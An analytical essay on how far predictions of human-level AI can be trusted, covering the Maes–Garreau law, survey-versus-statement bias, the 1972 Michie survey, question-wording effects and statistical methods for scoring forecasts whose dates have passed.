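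Real predictions would never fit so exactly, so a fair test has to allow for scatter. Suppose people aim for the end of their lives but miss by amounts with a standard deviation of 45 years, as in Sotala's values, and that the misses have nothing to do with age. If ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, the correlation would be

−15 / √(15² + 45²) ≈ −0.32

To test the law, AI Impacts' data must therefore distinguish a correlation of −0.017 from the −0.32 that the law implies, which is much harder than distinguishing it from −1. With 60 independent entries, the standard error of the correlation is about 0.13, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.27 to 0.24, so −0.32 is only just outside it.

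Small changes to the assumptions can affect whether the value implied by the law falls inside the interval. If the predictors' ages have a standard deviation of 10 years, the law implies −0.22, well inside the interval. If only 37 people have known ages, the interval extends to −0.34 and includes the original value of −0.32. But leaving out the one extremely late prediction reduces the scatter to 35 years, and the law then implies −0.39, clearly outside the interval for 60 entries.

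If predicted times to AI have a standard deviation of about 45 years, a correlation of −0.017 means that someone twenty years older than another predictor expects AI about one year sooner. Under the strict law, they would expect it twenty years sooner. The confidence interval for this difference runs from about 16 years sooner to 14 years later, so these data are evidence against the strict law but are consistent with a fairly strong effect of age.

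AI Impacts allows that another effect, such as the date of the prediction, may be masking the law. Several early scientists, such as Minsky, were fairly young when they predicted that AI would arrive soon, which would weaken any tendency for older people to give shorter times. But only about six of the statements are from before 1980, so this can't hide much of the tendency.

The correlation between age and predicted time tests only the strong form. If people of every age predicted that AI would arrive in five to fifteen years, there would be no correlation, but nearly everyone under 65 would still expect to see it, as the weak form requires.

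### Uploading and wishful thinking

Maes collected predictions of downloading, also known as mind uploading, and Kelly collected predictions of the Singularity. AI Impacts suggests that the law may hold for these events but not for human-level AI. Uploading might directly save a person from death, but a machine that can do a person's job would not by itself. People who want to live would therefore have a reason to shift their predictions of uploading, but not their predictions of human-level AI.

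The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on what each predictor believes. Maes's colleagues, as Kelly describes them, thought that uploading would follow almost immediately after superhuman AI, so they expected AI and their rescue from death at about the same time. Armstrong and Sotala had such people in mind when they described the law as a "Rapture of the Nerds". The dataset also includes people without this stake in the answer, such as journalists who were asked when machines will think.

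A better test would compare predictors who had written that they hoped to survive through technology with those who had not. If the law is about survival, only the first group's dates should lie closer to their deaths than shuffling would produce. Nobody seems to have run this test on either version of the dataset, and each group would probably be tiny. AI Impacts' suggestion is therefore untested. If it is right, the later evidence does not count against Maes's original finding, but the suggestion adds no evidence for that finding.

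Kelly's second explanation was that life seems to change so quickly that people can't imagine the world after their own deaths, so they expect future technologies to arrive within their lifetimes. This would produce the weak form of the law. It would also apply to technologies that people dread, whereas wishful thinking should apply only to those they want. Comparing the dates that hopeful and fearful people predict for the same technology would help to distinguish the two explanations.

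Wishful thinking matters more than the law itself in deciding how far to trust predictions of AI, because what people want has little to do with when AI will arrive. AI Impacts treats the law as one easily checked case of wishful thinking, and its failure as evidence against wishes having a strong influence. This reasoning is fair but limited, because someone of 30 and someone of 70 may both want AI soon. If both gave dates ten years earlier than their honest estimates, the bias would be large, but comparing predictions by age would not reveal it. AI Impacts therefore also proposed testing whether people who think AI will be good for society expect it sooner.

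### Age in later surveys

Surveys of AI researchers allow better tests, since respondents all answer the same question at about the same time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reports AI Impacts' 2016 survey, examines whether several characteristics predicted a respondent's median time to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). One was seniority, measured as years since starting a PhD, a rough proxy for age.

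Seniority made no clear difference to the expected wait. Respondents one standard deviation more senior expected to wait about 10 per cent longer, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 15 per cent shorter to 42 per cent longer (*p* = 0.47). Under the strict law, they should have expected a shorter wait. If one standard deviation was about eight years, which is a guess, a typical wait of 45 years should have fallen to 37, or by about 18 per cent. That is slightly outside the interval, so this survey is also weak evidence against the strict law.

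The 2016 averages could also mislead someone into concluding that AI researchers expect HLMI just in time to save their own lives. The respondents had started their PhDs 8.6 years earlier on average. If they began at about 24, they were about 33 and had 47 years left before turning 80, and their combined forecast put HLMI 45 years away. But the more senior respondents didn't give shorter times, and by December 2024 the same survey question was producing a wait of 18 years. The wait had fallen by 27 years in about eight years, which is too much for the researchers' ageing to explain.

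Predictions differed far more by where respondents had studied than by how senior they were. Grace and colleagues found that respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with degrees from North America. Differences in how long the two groups expect to live can't plausibly explain this 44-year gap.

A 2019 survey included both age and the test of wishful thinking that AI Impacts had proposed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports an analysis of 289 machine learning researchers, using years since the undergraduate degree as a proxy for age. Older respondents predicted that human-level AI would arrive slightly sooner, the opposite of the 2016 result, but again the difference could easily be due to chance.

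The respondents had also given probabilities for outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad for humanity, and the analysts combined these into one score for each person. People who expected better outcomes did not expect human-level machine intelligence noticeably sooner. The coefficient was −0.028, which is in the direction wishful thinking would produce, but the standard error was 0.123, more than four times as large. Even a clear relationship would have been hard to interpret, since people may become more hopeful about a technology because they expect to see it.

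The paper says that anyone citing these regressions should mention that none of its significant results would survive a correction for multiple comparisons. It also suggests that the models may have had too many variables for the sample size. Such models can miss a real but modest influence of age or hope, so finding no effect is weaker evidence that none exists.

The same surveys allow a rough test of Maes's hypothesis about differences between the sexes. According to Kelly, she thought that women might have less desire for immortality in silicon because pregnancy and birth already give them a more biological way of copying themselves. If that desire leads people to predict earlier dates, women should give later dates than men. In both surveys women gave somewhat earlier dates, but neither difference was significant. Only about 5 per cent of the 2016 respondents were women, and the questions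 were about machine intelligence, not uploading.

Following individuals over time would be the most direct test. A person's expected year of death barely changes from one year to the next, so under the strict law their predicted date for AI should stay fixed as they get older. *Forecasting AI Progress* includes 49 researchers who gave predictions in both 2016 and 2019. Their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, contrary to the law, but with so few people the 14-year shift was not statistically significant.

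## Comparing public statements with survey answers

Wishful thinking would make each person's date too early. Public statements can also be too early as a group, even when each person gives an honest and unbiased date, because people who expect human-level AI soon may be more likely to speak publicly. A survey can include people who would otherwise have said nothing. AI Impacts therefore expected surveys to sample opinion more evenly, and public statements to come more often from people with exciting things to say or strong agendas.

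Suppose 100 researchers hold the views in the table below. Half of those who expect human-level AI within 25 years publish their predictions, but only one in ten of the others do.

| Expected time to AI | Researchers | Researchers who publish |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20 | 10 |
| 25 years | 20 | 10 |
| 40 years | 20 | 2 |
| 60 years | 20 | 2 |
| 100 years | 20 | 2 |

The median forecast among all 100 researchers is 40 years until human-level AI. The median of the 26 published forecasts is 25 years, although nobody has exaggerated or made a mistake.

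People may also say one thing in public and another in an anonymous questionnaire. A professor who privately expects AI in 40 years might tell a journalist 25 years because it makes a better story. Comparing public statements with survey answers measures the combined effect of this and self-selection. To separate the two, someone would have to survey people who had already published a date and check whether their answers matched it.

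### AI Impacts' comparison

AI Impacts compared surveys from 2005 to 2012 with statements by similar people in the edited dataset. The table shows the median predicted date from each source and how many years later the survey median was.

| Survey | Similar people in the dataset | Median in statements | Median in survey | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel's AI researchers, 2011–12 | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
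| Kruel's AGI researchers, 2011–12 | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| Bainbridge, 2005 | others | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 | AGI researchers and others | 2033–2062 | 2050 | in range |
| Klein, 2007 | futurists and others | 2030–2062 | 2050 | in range |
| AI@50, 2006 | AI researchers and others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | in range |

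AGI-09 and AI@50 were conferences. Bainbridge's 26 respondents had contributed to reports on nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, and few of them worked in AI. Klein's survey had 888 respondents, but Müller and Bostrom describe it as informal.

AI Impacts concludes that surveys give dates "on the order of a decade later" than public statements by similar groups, and calls this a ballpark estimate. On another page about the same comparison, it puts the gap at roughly zero to two decades. It infers that self-selection probably makes the median public statement less than a decade too early.

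The four differences in the table average just under ten years, but that average depends heavily on Bainbridge's survey. AI Impacts compares the survey with a median of 2062 for statements by people outside AI and futurism. The same page gives 2101 as the median for that group's predictions since 2000. The 2062 figure may include the group's three predictions from before 2000, although AI Impacts doesn't explain the discrepancy. If the comparison used 2101, the survey's median would be 16 years earlier than the median for public statements, and the four differences would average zero.

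Even without this problem, there are too few statements to measure a gap of ten years. The median for AI researchers since 2000 comes from 16 predictions. If their dates have the 26-year standard deviation that Armstrong and colleagues found in the original dataset, the margin of error for that median is about 16 years either way. That margin is larger than the difference for Kruel's AI researchers, and it doesn't include the uncertainty in his results.

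The size of the gap is unclear for the three surveys "in range". AI Impacts couldn't match their mixed groups of respondents to one category, so it gave a range from one category's median to another's. For example, the Future of Humanity Institute's survey gave 2050. That is 17 years later than public statements would suggest if its respondents were mostly like the AGI researchers, but 12 years earlier if they were mostly like the others.

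Two of these medians are also imprecise. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) puts Klein's between 2030 and 2050, and the comparison uses the later year. It puts the AI@50 median more than 50 years away, so the true figure is later than 2056 and could be beyond the top of its range.

AI Impacts counted Kruel's interviews as both public statements and survey answers, because it considers them something between the two. This makes the two groups look more alike. Suppose ten people who volunteered a date expect AI in 30 years on average, and ten interviewees expect it in 50. If the interviewees also count as statements, the average for statements rises to 40 years and the gap shrinks from 20 years to 10. The effect could be large here, because Kruel's interviewees account for more than a third of the forecasts in the edited dataset. AI Impacts also compared the other surveys with a group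 that includes these interviewees, which could shrink those gaps too.

The coding of the statements also makes the gap look smaller than it is. A minPY can be later than the year by which the speaker thinks AI is more likely than not to have arrived, whereas many of the surveys asked for that year directly. If the true median for AI researchers' statements were 2045 rather than 2051, the difference from Kruel's survey would be 17 years instead of 11.

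These last two problems make the gap look smaller, so a decade could be an underestimate. But the figure of 2062 may exaggerate the gap, and the matching could make it look either larger or smaller. AI Impacts' data fit its expectation that volunteers give earlier dates, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

### The Michie survey

The best evidence of what early researchers thought when asked is a 1972 survey. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. He wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the field's progress, so he could only record samples of opinion.

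Michie himself gave no date for human-level AI. He thought primitive working models of an integrated intelligent system were not far off, but left the time needed to bring them near human performance as "a topic for separate consideration". Someone searching for dated predictions would therefore have found none from him, although he led work in the field and was optimistic about its next steps.

The respondents estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level".

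| Time to AI | Dates | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | by 1992 | 27% |
| more than 20 and up to 50 years | 1993–2022 | 32% |
| more than 50 years | after 2022 | 42% |

These percentages come from Muehlhauser and add up to 101 because of rounding. Fewer than a third of the respondents expected human-level AI by 1992, and the median answer was 50 years.

The true median may have been somewhat shorter. Grace (2015) noted in *Michie and overoptimism* that, with so few options, someone who expected AI in 35 years might have rounded up to 50. If the middle group's true estimates were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, still slightly longer than the 30 to 40 years that Grace gives for almost all the later surveys she knew of. She concluded that AI researchers had not simply predicted "twenty years" every year since the Dartmouth conference.

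Most of Michie's respondents thought that success in the field would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. Of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming". Many of these researchers therefore took the prospect of powerful machines seriously without expecting them soon.

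The article says little about how the survey worked, and according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether Michie ran it himself. The percentages are a better guide than that page's statement that almost all the respondents expected human-level systems to take more than twenty years, which doesn't fit the 27 per cent who chose twenty years or less.

The original dataset hid most of this information, because Armstrong and Sotala counted the whole survey as one prediction. Grace counted 63 respondents to the survey, perhaps because four people skipped the question about dates, and only eleven other predictions from before 1980. (She found what looked like a twelfth, but it was the same survey again, entered under the names of Firschein and Coles, who had mentioned it in a paper.)

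Suppose the other eleven early predictors all expected AI within twenty years. If the survey counts as one prediction of 50 years, 11 of the 12 early predictions (92 per cent) are for twenty years or less. About 17 of the 63 survey respondents chose twenty years or less, so counting each respondent separately gives about 28 of 74 people (38 per cent). The first count makes early researchers look almost unanimously optimistic, even though most of the people with recorded views expected a longer wait.

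The survey respondents probably influenced each other, so counting each answer separately overstates the evidence somewhat. But their answers are surely stronger evidence than one person's opinion, and counting the survey as a single entry can't show that their predicted dates spanned several decades.

According to AI Impacts, Armstrong and Sotala also compared the survey's answers with public statements, and they too found that the survey gave later dates. AI Impacts rejected this comparison because the statements came mostly from recent decades and the survey from the early 1970s, so the two groups differed in much more than whether they had been asked for a prediction. Researchers in the 2000s had seen thirty more years of successes and failures and had vastly faster computers. AI Impacts added that comparing the survey only with statements from its own time would probably have shown a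 larger gap, since the earliest statements tend to be the most optimistic, but there would have been very few statements to compare.

Using the 1972 survey to correct the reputation of the field's founders raises a similar problem. Simon and Minsky made their predictions in the 1960s, and Muehlhauser found that most AI researchers had begun to realise how hard the problem was by the early to mid 1970s. Some respondents may have been as optimistic as Simon in 1960 and changed their minds by 1972. The survey is good evidence against the claim that AI researchers were always wildly optimistic, but weaker evidence about what the majority who made no public predictions thought in 1960.

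### Who answers surveys

Surveys also have selection problems, because researchers choose whom to invite and the people they invite choose whether to answer. At a 2012 AGI conference, 65 per cent of those invited to take a survey did so, the highest response rate in AI Impacts' list. The high rate makes the answers more likely to represent the attendees, but people who attend an AGI conference are already interested in AGI and are not necessarily typical of AI researchers. In a 2013 survey of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, whose members probably had more typical views, only 10 per cent replied.

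AI Impacts avoided the conference problem in its own 2023 survey by inviting everyone who had published at any of six leading AI venues in the previous year and whose email address it could find. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15 per cent) responded. AI Impacts had first run a pilot with two groups of about a thousand people and offered payment to only one. Based on the results, it offered everyone $50. Payment helps because it gives people who don't care about the subject a reason to respond.

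Grace and colleagues also limited what people could learn about the survey's content before agreeing to take it. Only 7.6 per cent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts for the subject did not dominate the sample. The researchers checked for response bias and found none that would change the results much.

A response rate of 15 per cent still leaves the views of the other 85 per cent unknown. This matters only if people's willingness to respond is related to the date they expect, but the relationship need not be strong. In the invented group of 100 researchers, the survey median would fall from 40 years to 25 if people with short timelines were just over one and a half times as likely to answer as everyone else. The fall would be the same with an overall response rate of 15 per cent or 50 per cent.

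Response rates can differ by nearly that much in practice. In the 2023 survey, researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69 per cent as likely to take part as the average person contacted. If prominent researchers had very different expectations, their lower response rate could move the median noticeably. AI Impacts found that seniority had little effect on respondents' views about extremely bad outcomes from AI, and in the 2016 survey it had no clear effect on the dates they predicted. But both checks cover only people who responded, so they would miss a senior researcher who ignored the invitation because the question seemed silly.

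### How the wording changes the answer

The wording of a question can change the median by much more than a decade. In the 2023 survey, asking about every occupation instead of every task moved the date for a 50% chance from 2047 to 2116.

Grace and colleagues point to differences in what came before each question as a possible explanation. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first gave dates for automating the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such a job may well give a later date for automating all jobs.

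The format of a survey question affects the answers even when the event stays the same. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of machines doing every task. The other half gave the probability that this would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. Answers in the first format implied a 50 per cent chance within 17 years, compared with 34 years in the second. Earlier surveys had shown the same pattern, so the difference is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample.

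Public statements are closer to the first format, because people usually name a year rather than give a probability for a given year. The fairest comparison is therefore with that format's 17-year figure. Comparing a statement with the survey's combined forecast of 24 years could produce a gap of about seven years from the difference in format alone.

Other questions give an even wider range of results. Respondents in 2023 estimated what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 years. The economist Robin Hanson had informally put a similar question to about ten AI experts, asking about progress in their subfields over the previous twenty years. About half of them said 5 to 10 per cent of the way. At 10 per cent every twenty years, going the whole way would take 200 years. According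 to AI Impacts, its 2016 survey included questions like Hanson's, and the answers didn't appear to imply such long waits, though nobody had analysed the data carefully.

The surveys that AI Impacts compared with public statements also differed in the milestone they asked about. AGI-09's date is for passing the Turing test. Klein asked when AI would surpass human-level intelligence, and AI@50 asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of it. Bainbridge asked when the computing power and knowledge would exist to build a machine functionally equivalent to the human brain. Kruel required only that AI be roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and told his interviewees to assume favourable political and economic conditions.

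Wording affected the 2023 results so strongly that these differences could easily create or hide a ten-year gap. Bainbridge, Klein and AI@50 also asked for a predicted date without mentioning probability. Some respondents may have named the year by which they thought human-level AI was more likely than not, while others may have named a later year by which they were nearly sure it would arrive. This could help explain why Bainbridge's date was so late.

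### Statements by company leaders

Self-selection should be especially strong among the heads of AI companies. Grace and colleagues list OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that aim to build general human-level or transformative AI. Someone who thought such AI was a century away would be unlikely to lead one of these companies. Leaders also have reasons to sound confident, since they need investors and recruits. But they see systems that their companies haven't released, so their early dates may partly reflect better information.

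A researcher comparing a leader's statement from 2025 or 2026 with a survey has to check how confident the leader was. If a chief executive says that machines *could* outdo people at every task by 2027, this doesn't conflict with the 2023 survey, whose combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of that happening by then. If the executive says that machines *probably will* do so by 2027, the gap is 20 years, because the combined forecast didn't reach 50 per cent until 2047. The gap is 15 years if the researcher uses AI Impacts' survey from December 2024, which is closer in time to the statement and gave 2042 as the 50 per cent date.

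The predictions also have to be about the same event. If the executive predicts that AI will write complete software products by 2028, that shouldn't be compared with the survey dates for AI doing every task. Respondents to the 2023 survey thought there was at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model (adjust an existing model with further training). They and the executive might largely agree, even if a headline calling the prediction "AGI by 2028" makes it look two decades earlier than the survey dates.

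The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel is a closer match for a prediction about all work done on a computer, because its definition of AGI leaves out physical tasks. Suppose an executive says in 2026 that a system able to do all such work will probably exist by 2030. The panel's median expert said 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the date for even odds is later, so the gap is more than twenty years even with closely matched definitions.

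The institute's 2025 results give little support to the idea that the leader's access to unreleased systems explains a gap like that, since industry panellists and academic computer scientists made similar forecasts. But the industry panellists may not have seen the most advanced systems, and the team behind the December 2024 survey thought it had reached too few researchers from the leading companies.

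A better test would be to survey a leader's technical staff anonymously, using the leader's definition and asking for a probability. If people with access to the same systems gave much later dates, that access could not explain why the leader's date is earlier. If they gave the same dates, the result would be harder to interpret, because people who expect human-level AI soon may be more likely to join the company.

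## Scoring the predictions whose dates have passed

By 2012, the dates of 15 of the 95 timeline predictions had passed without human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala treated these 15 as failed. Most came from before the "AI winter", a slump in the field that Armstrong and Sotala placed in the 1980s and 1990s. They charted how far in the future the failed predictions had put human-level AI, and saw "an uncanny similarity" to their charts for experts and non-experts.

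Those two charts are based on the misread column, but the mistake matters little here because the two groups still add up to the whole dataset. The charts also include the 15 failed predictions, so Armstrong and Sotala were partly comparing those predictions with themselves. The 15 make up less than a sixth of the data, so they can't explain much of the similarity.

The number 15 depends partly on how Armstrong read ambiguous deadlines, which he listed among his judgement calls in *AI timeline prediction data*. Suppose someone wrote "within thirty years" in 1990. Reading that as a range and taking the midpoint gives 2005, which had failed by 2012, while reading it as an end date gives 2020, which was still open. The choice of reading can therefore both make a prediction count as failed and shorten the time it allowed.

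### From past failures to current predictions

In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong argued from the failed predictions that current ones are probably unreliable too. His argument has four premises:

1. The predictions that have come due were wrong.
2. They were wrong because of bias, which tends to dominate when experts get no feedback.
3. Current predictors put AI about as far ahead as those earlier predictors did.
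4. Well-informed, unbiased predictors would be extremely unlikely to arrive at the same distribution as biased ones.

He concluded that current predictors probably share the old biases, though he allowed that AI might really be close this time.

All 15 dates were wrong, but no other result was possible. Until human-level AI exists, the only predictions about its timing that can come true are those that say it won't arrive by a given date. Muehlhauser quotes Claude Shannon, who wrote in 1963 that he didn't expect "spectacular results" within a decade or two from simulating the brain's neurons, unless neurophysiology made a breakthrough. Muehlhauser thought Shannon's expectations looked reasonable in hindsight. A list of arrival dates leaves out successes like that, so 15 failures out of 15 doesn't measure how often predictions about AI fail.

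The failures are also weaker evidence of bias than they seem. Suppose 15 people each name a year by which they think an event has an even chance of happening. If the 15 events are unrelated, the chance that all 15 people will be wrong is 1 in 32,768. If they all name the same year for the same event, the chance is 1 in 2. The real predictors named different years for roughly the same event, so their 15 failures count as more than one independent mistake but far fewer than 15.

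### Which predictions could have failed by 2012

A more serious problem with the similarity between the charts is that the failed set excludes long-range predictions by definition, which statisticians call truncation. A prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it looked less than 42 years ahead. The limit was 17 years for a prediction from 1995 and seven for one from 2005. If predictors had behaved the same way in every decade, the failed predictions should have been shorter-range than the rest.

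AI Impacts illustrates this with an imaginary history in which some people predict AI in 10 years, some in 20 and some in 30. To see how strong the effect can be, suppose that 30 people make predictions in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, with ten choosing each length of time, and that AI still hasn't arrived at the end of 2010.

| Predicted time to AI | Made by 2000 | Failed by the end of 2010 | New predictions in 2010 that would make the totals match |
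|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 20 years | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 30 years | 30 | 10 | 0 |

The failed predictions are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, although people chose the three distances equally often. The full collection would have the same ratio only if the people of 2010 heavily favoured short predictions, as in the last column, which would make the full totals 90, 60 and 30. A match between failed predictions and all predictions can therefore mean that current predictors differ from their predecessors.

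Truncation matters a good deal in the real dataset, because the typical prediction is for about twenty years ahead and the predictions are also about twenty years apart. AI Impacts points out that truncation would hardly matter if the groups of predictions were a century apart, since the dates of nearly all the older ones would have passed.

Armstrong had anticipated part of this objection. He noticed that the failed predictions included no very long ones, but said this was because nobody in the dataset had looked more than fifty years ahead before the 1990s, not because too little time had passed to disprove such predictions.

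His reply deals with early predictions of more than fifty years, but not with shorter ones whose dates had not passed by 2012. For example, someone who said "forty years" in 1975 was predicting 2015. There seems to be at least one such prediction, because a reader who redrew Armstrong's scatter plot found an expert who, in about 1979, had named a date after 2015. The reply also doesn't cover the 1990s and 2000s, when people made most of the predictions. Only the shortest of those could have failed by 2012.

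The collection lacks early predictions of distant dates partly because it leaves out people who called AI impossible and reduces Michie's survey to one entry. A reader of Armstrong's post vaguely remembered an early survey with answers of more than fifty years, and suggested splitting surveys into individual predictions where possible.

A fairer comparison uses every prediction from each period, whether or not its date has passed. AI Impacts compared predictions from before and after 2000 this way and found that both groups put AI a similar number of years away. This supports Armstrong's third premise without relying on the failed predictions alone. AI Impacts accepts that if the earlier methods were unsuccessful, the similarity is "some mark against current methods". However, the six predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic, and people usually mean those when they talk about the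 field's failures.

### Why similar distances don't mean similar accuracy

Generations that all put AI equally far ahead won't be equally accurate. If people in 1960, 1980, 2000 and 2020 all say "twenty years", and AI arrives in 2040, their errors are 60, 40, 20 and 0 years. If AI ever arrives and people keep saying "twenty years" until it does, those who say it twenty years beforehand will be right.

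The last group, from 2020, could be right by luck rather than skill. If people would have said "twenty years" whatever they had learned, their answer contains no information about when AI will come.

Armstrong thought it "extraordinarily unlikely" that well-informed predictors would happen to resemble biased ones, and his conclusion depends heavily on how unlikely that is. Suppose biased predictors would produce a matching chart 60 per cent of the time. If well-informed predictors would do so only 1 per cent of the time, someone who began with even odds should end up 98 per cent confident that current predictors are biased. If well-informed predictors would do so 30 per cent of the time, that confidence should be 67 per cent. The second assumption seems nearer the truth, because there were only 15 failed predictions and Armstrong judged the match by eye. The similarity is a reason for some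 suspicion, but not for as much confidence as he placed in it.

### Using predictions that are still open

Michie's survey is a real example of how misleading it is to score only the predictions that have come due. At the start of 1993, a scorer could have marked 27 per cent of the respondents wrong, all of whom had said twenty years or less. A scorer who looked only at them would have concluded that researchers in 1972 were wildly optimistic, although the median answer was fifty years. Even at the end of 2022, about two fifths of the answers had still not come due.

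Survival methods, which statisticians developed for data such as how long patients live, can use predictions whose dates have not yet passed. If a patient is still alive when a trial ends, the researcher does not know the date of death but knows the patient lived at least that long. Similarly, each year without human-level AI is evidence about every forecast, including those with distant dates.

To use this evidence, a scorer asks how much probability each forecaster gave to what has happened so far. If a forecaster thinks AI has the same chance of arriving in every year, and an even chance of arriving within *m* years, the probability of no AI after *t* years is

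2^(−*t*/*m*)

The table applies this to four forecasts made in 1976, on the assumption that human-level AI still doesn't exist in 2026, fifty years later.

| Even odds of AI within | Status in 2026 | Probability given to no AI by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | failed | 3% |
| 25 years | failed | 25% |
| 50 years | just due | 50% |
| 100 years | open | 71% |

In a simple count, the first two forecasters both count equally as failures and the fourth is not scored. Comparing the probabilities shows that the evidence favours the hundred-year forecaster over the ten-year one by a factor of about 23, but over the 25-year one by less than three. Missing the date therefore does not badly discredit someone who said "25 years" in 1976.

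The method has two weaknesses. Hardly any predictors gave probabilities for more than one year, so the scorer has to assume how they would have spread their probability across the other years, and a different assumption would change the last column. The method also gives better scores to people who doubted that human-level AI would come soon, until it arrives. A person who said "never" in effect gave a probability of 100 per cent to no human-level AI by 2026, and so has the best score. That score would fall to zero on the day human-level AI arrived.

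The best-known survival technique, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, needs some events to have happened, so it can't estimate when human-level AI will arrive, but it is useful for collections of smaller milestones. Suppose a researcher in 2026 is following four milestones that people named in 2006 and four that people named in 2016. AI reached one from each group after five years and another from 2006 after 15 years, and the other five are still open. The median wait for the three it reached is five years. But after five years, six of the eight milestones (75 per cent) were still unmet. The three open milestones from 2016 drop out of the calculation after ten years, because they have been followed for only that long. That leaves three from 2006, one of which AI reached at 15 years. The estimated share unmet after 15 years is therefore 0.75 × 2/3, or 50 per cent, which puts the median wait at about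 15 years, three times the median for the milestones AI has reached.

### How many predictions are due by the end of 2026

Fifteen of the 95 original predictions had already failed in 2012, and more have failed since. Armstrong's dates for the 95 have a median of 2030, so at most 47 are earlier than that. By the end of 2026, between 15 and 47 will have come due, which is fewer than half. At least 48 will have come due by the end of 2030, so more predictions may come due from 2027 to 2030 than did from 2013 to 2026.

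The median minPYs that AI Impacts gives for its edited dataset imply that at least nine of the 18 predictions made before 2000 have passed their dates, but at most 20 of the 41 made since then.

Truncation still affects any comparison made now. If someone told Alexander Kruel in 2011 that AI was twenty years away, that prediction can't be counted as a failure before 2031. A chart of predictions due by 2026 would include only those of Kruel's interviewees who expected AI within about 15 years, which would make the group look far more optimistic than it was.

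### Whether the target has been reached

Counting a prediction as failed because its date has passed assumes that human-level AI doesn't yet exist. People disagree about whether the systems of 2026 qualify as AGI. *2025 in AI predictions* says that "AGI" is becoming a less useful term over time, and that it is especially important for predictors to say what would settle the question.

The dispute doesn't affect the 15 predictions that had failed by 2012, since no serious definition would put human-level AI that early. It matters for dates from about 2013 to 2026, and for the size of the errors. Two scorers could disagree about which of two predictions was better. If one decides that the systems of 2026 qualify, a prediction of 2026 is exactly right and a prediction of 2045 is 19 years too late. The other might use the Forecasting Research Institute's more demanding definition of AGI, for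 which the institute's median expert in 2026 gave a conditional date of 2050. If such a system arrives then, the prediction of 2026 is 24 years too early and the prediction of 2045 is only five years too early.

Turing's prediction needs its own scoring criterion, because a chatbot could pass his five-minute test without being able to do anybody's job. If a chatbot first met his standard after 2000, Turing's date was too early, but that chatbot wouldn't fulfil Simon's prediction of machines able to do any human work.

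Even for Turing's prediction, a single successful test might not be conclusive. If a machine fools 10 of 30 interrogators, its success rate in the test is 33 per cent, above the 30 per cent he predicted. But the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 16 to 50 per cent, so its true rate could easily be below 30 per cent. The interrogators also have to be average, since people who talk to chatbots every day may be harder to fool than the public of 1950 would have been.

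Vague wording can make a prediction impossible to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) gives the example of a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. He asks whether a machine would count if it only did well on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess. By the chess standard the forecast came true, since the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

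Some scorers use an intermediate grade. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, had forecast that a cyber attack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. AI risks did reach the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, but the graders found no evidence of an emergency debate triggered by an attack. They marked the prediction "partial", though a stricter scorer would call it a miss. Scorers could give the same grade to an old prediction of human-level AI by 2026. If many predictions are graded as partial successes, the average score depends heavily on how much credit each one gets.

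### Forecasts with clearer outcomes

Several readers of Armstrong's 2012 post suggested scoring predictions about things computers had since done, such as playing chess, and comparing them with the same people's dates for human-level AI. Herbert Simon made both kinds of prediction. His 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years was thirty years too early. In a 1961 discussion, Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than a person, but gave no date, and John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long they would have to wait.

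Another reader doubted that there were long series of predictions about anything except chess, and expected computers to have mastered Go "by 2030 or so". AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. A scorer would mark the prediction correct, although it was about 14 years too cautious. Counting hits and misses therefore favors pessimists over optimists, because a prediction counts as a success even if AI arrives long before the deadline.

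The 2014 article by Armstrong and colleagues contains the most detailed scoring of one AI forecaster. They split the predictions for 2009 in Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book into 172 statements. Nine volunteers each assessed at least ten of these in random order, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011.

| Verdict | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
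| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not classify | 58 | 11% |

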